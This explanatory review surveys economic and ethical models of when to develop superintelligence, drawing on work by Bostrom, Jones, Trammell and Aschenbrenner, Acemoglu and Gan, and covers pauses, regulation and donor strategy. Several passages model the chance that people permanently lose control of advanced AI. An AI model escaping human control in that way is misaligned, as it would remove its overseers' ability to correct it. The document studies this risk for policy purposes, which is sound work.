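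Many of these delays are probably too short. The model converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The average person may have 40 years left but is unlikely to die this year, because the world's population is fairly young. With a death rate of 1 percent, which allows for some ageing during the wait, the same formula gives a delay of about eight and a half years instead of the eight months in the table.

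The best delay also depends on how people value the future. With a 50 percent risk and 1 percent yearly progress, it rises from zero to 29 years if people value future years 3 percent less for each year they have to wait. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls back to zero. The best date differs between people, because someone who is old, ill or poor has more to gain from speed, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the risk to fall.

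Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people in every area, because they can then study the actual system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. By then, a starting risk of 50 percent has fallen to about 26 percent. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. This advice depends on rates of safety progress that he assumed rather than measured.

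In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves future generations out of it.

### If future people count too

If future people count, delay matters far less than the risk of extinction. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10^29 potential lives if computers can run human minds, and over 10^13 if they cannot. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

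The two ethical views often lead to the same decision. Waiting is better on both views if a year's delay lowers the risk by a full percentage point. The views lead to different decisions if the delay lowers the risk only from 20 to 19.8 percent, which would be bad for people alive today but excellent for future generations.

The ten-million-year figure assumes that civilisation would be very safe after the transition. If civilisation instead faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year forever, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, and reducing risk now by one percentage point would justify only ten years' delay. Delay is also justified only if it lowers the total risk, including the risk of war, pandemics or permanent stagnation in the meantime. If delay raises the total risk, people who care about the distant future have the strongest reason to oppose it.

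### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Bostrom's case for speed depends on AI making lives longer. The prospect of greater wealth alone justifies much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers AI that would raise growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should accept a risk of about one in three. If each doubling adds half as much as the last (a risk aversion coefficient of 2), all later doublings together add only as much as the first, and the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when the coefficient is above one, however much AI speeds up growth.

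Explosive growth is a weak reason to hurry, but a cure for ageing is a much better one. Jones calculates that if AI halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people should accept a 25 percent risk of being killed by it, since that is as bad for them as dying of cancer. Bostrom adds that if a cure for ageing became likely without superintelligence, people could wait much longer before building it.

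Societies can also spend more on safety without slowing down, though this works only if the spending improves safety quickly enough. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly recommends pursuing growth and safety with separate policies, as many governments do with growth and clean energy.

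### Does going faster add danger or shorten it?

A slower transition could be more dangerous than a fast one. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from living with a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. Suppose many people can engineer pathogens before good defences exist, and this creates a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If the defences take 50 years to develop, the total risk is about 10 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defences arrive in 25 years and the total risk is about 5 percent. Stopping before the defences are ready would be worst, because the yearly risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

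Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise with development and then fall. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that Thorstad criticised an earlier model by Aschenbrenner for tying risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this problem because it treats technology as the source of the risk.

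Speed affects transition risk differently. Ten experiments that each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of about 10 percent, whether they take a decade or a century. If rushing doubles each one's risk, the total rises to 18 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. Their case for speed also assumes that policy responds sensibly and that all technologies accelerate together. AI might accelerate them unevenly, since it could make pathogens easier to design before it makes vaccines faster to produce. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stagnation, but it doesn't settle whether 30 percent a year is too fast.

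Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) are more cautious because they assume that people can learn about a technology's harms before using it everywhere. In their model, adoption should start slowly and speed up if the technology proves safe. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth means that adoption should be slower.

These models reach different conclusions largely because their assumptions differ about what happens during a delay. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn, and Bostrom assumes that safety improves. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, the world remains in danger. In Jones's model, the risk comes from using AI at all, so delay achieves nothing.

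*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Slowing down without doing more safety research leaves the risk of each advance unchanged and adds months of living with dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, AI goes from automating programming to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it. Starting with a period of only safety research and delaying each advance by up to a year lowers that chance to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years.

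These figures make the delay worthwhile under either ethical view, but they rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan assumes that research using all the company's computing power halves the danger every 2.9 months. The final system needs almost six halvings to meet the scenario's safety limit, which would take about 17 months. If each halving took a year, meeting the limit would take nearly six years.

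### Plans that assume 2 percent growth

Most governments face a more ordinary timing problem: their long-term plans for pensions, debt and climate assume growth of around 2 percent a year. Much faster growth would not simply make these plans easier to afford.

Suppose a government's debt equals a year of national output and its budget balances apart from interest. If growth rose to 10 percent and the government still paid 2 percent real interest, its debt would shrink to 47 percent of output in ten years. But the interest-rate equation used by Chow and colleagues implies a real rate of around 11 percent if investors expect such growth. At that rate, the debt would rise to 109 percent of output. Governments that had already locked in fixed rates for decades would benefit most.

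Pensions that depend on payroll taxes could run short even in a boom. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI, but workers' share of income falls to 45 percent. If that share would have been about 60 percent without AI, total pay would be almost the same in both cases, and so would payroll tax revenue.

Twenty years of 10 percent growth would make the economy 4.5 times as large as 20 years of 2 percent growth would, so emissions per unit of output would have to be 4.5 times lower to meet the same climate target. A legal cap on emissions would still hold, though permits might become very expensive. A carbon tax set for ordinary growth could allow far more pollution than intended.

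Planning for the median forecast is sensible when faster growth than expected would do little harm. A pension fund that plans for 2 percent growth will probably have money to spare if growth reaches 10 percent, but it cannot pay its pensioners if it plans for 10 percent and gets 2. The median is a poor guide to preparing for rare disasters. If spending $1 billion on preparation would prevent $50 billion of damage in a fast transition, the spending is worthwhile even if such a transition has only a 5 percent chance of happening and the median forecast therefore doesn't include one.

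Governments could also pass laws now that take effect only if certain indicators change. For example, a law could automatically move part of the tax burden from wages to capital if workers' share of income fell below a set level. Such triggers avoid changes that turn out to be unnecessary, but economic data arrive late. A rule that required two years of 15 percent growth would take effect when the economy was already a third larger. Output is an even worse trigger for AI safety rules because a catastrophe could come before growth changed, so those rules should depend on tests of what AI systems can do.

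Bostrom's simulations support basing the decision to launch or wait on safety tests. In all eight scenarios, this policy did better than a date fixed in advance, by up to 3.6 percent. The tests shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario and lengthened it from 1.3 to 3.2 years in another. The advantage over a fixed date disappears if leaders ignore bad results.

Expiry dates suit rules that lawmakers have to write before they understand the problem, such as emergency powers or temporary limits on AI research. They are risky for protections that powerful groups want to end. If a ban on fully automated armies expired every three years, its opponents would only have to block one renewal. A rule should expire automatically only if losing it by accident would be easier to fix than keeping it too long.

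### Should donors spend now or invest?

Donors who want to improve the long-run future can spend now or invest and spend more later. At a real return of 5 percent, a fund grows by 63 percent in ten years. But people may have made the decisive choices by then, which would leave the money useless. If a dollar would otherwise do as much good as it does today, investing is better only if the chance of that is below 39 percent.

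People with different AI forecasts will therefore reach opposite conclusions. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues considered rapid AI progress by 2030 unlikely, which favours investing. The AI Futures Project's much earlier dates for advanced AI mostly favour spending. Neither forecast measures the chance that later spending will be useless, since many choices could remain open after advanced AI arrives.

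Explosive growth would make a fund larger but not necessarily more influential. If the fund and the world economy both grew by 30 percent a year, each would be almost 14 times larger after ten years, and the fund's share of world wealth would be unchanged. That share matters for political influence because donors compete with one another. For research, the amount of money matters more, and cheaper AI would let each dollar buy more of it. This suggests spending early on treaties, institutions and training, and saving some money for research that AI will be able to do cheaply.

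Donors could also invest in AI companies, whose shares might rise most in a fast transition, when the money would be especially useful. But the gains might come too late to spend, and the donors would profit from a race they may want to slow. If donors instead spend everything at once, the best projects may not be able to use all the money.

### Who could slow the transition?

No one fully controls the pace of AI development. The leading company could use its lead to pause and take extra precautions, and Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. He thinks any current lead is only a few months. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

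A government could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. If the pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another one when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. The pause might never end. If it did, AI could advance suddenly, because chips and algorithms might have kept improving in the meantime.

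An international agreement could reduce the pressure to race, but it would need inspections and might require intrusive enforcement. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were about equally advanced, they could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. This seems the most promising form of pause, since neither country would lose ground by pausing alone and the ban would not be permanent.

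Rules could also slow companies without stopping them. One option from the AI Futures Project would limit each leading company to a 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors, which could still add up to 11 percent over a year. Another option would reserve at least 25 percent of computing power for published safety research. Gan points out that it is uncertain how long a risk limit would delay companies and how much risk would remain if fixed shares of computing power were used instead.

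Governments were considering much broader proposals in late 2026. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). It had not become law by early December. In "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called for an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, but did not propose a pause.
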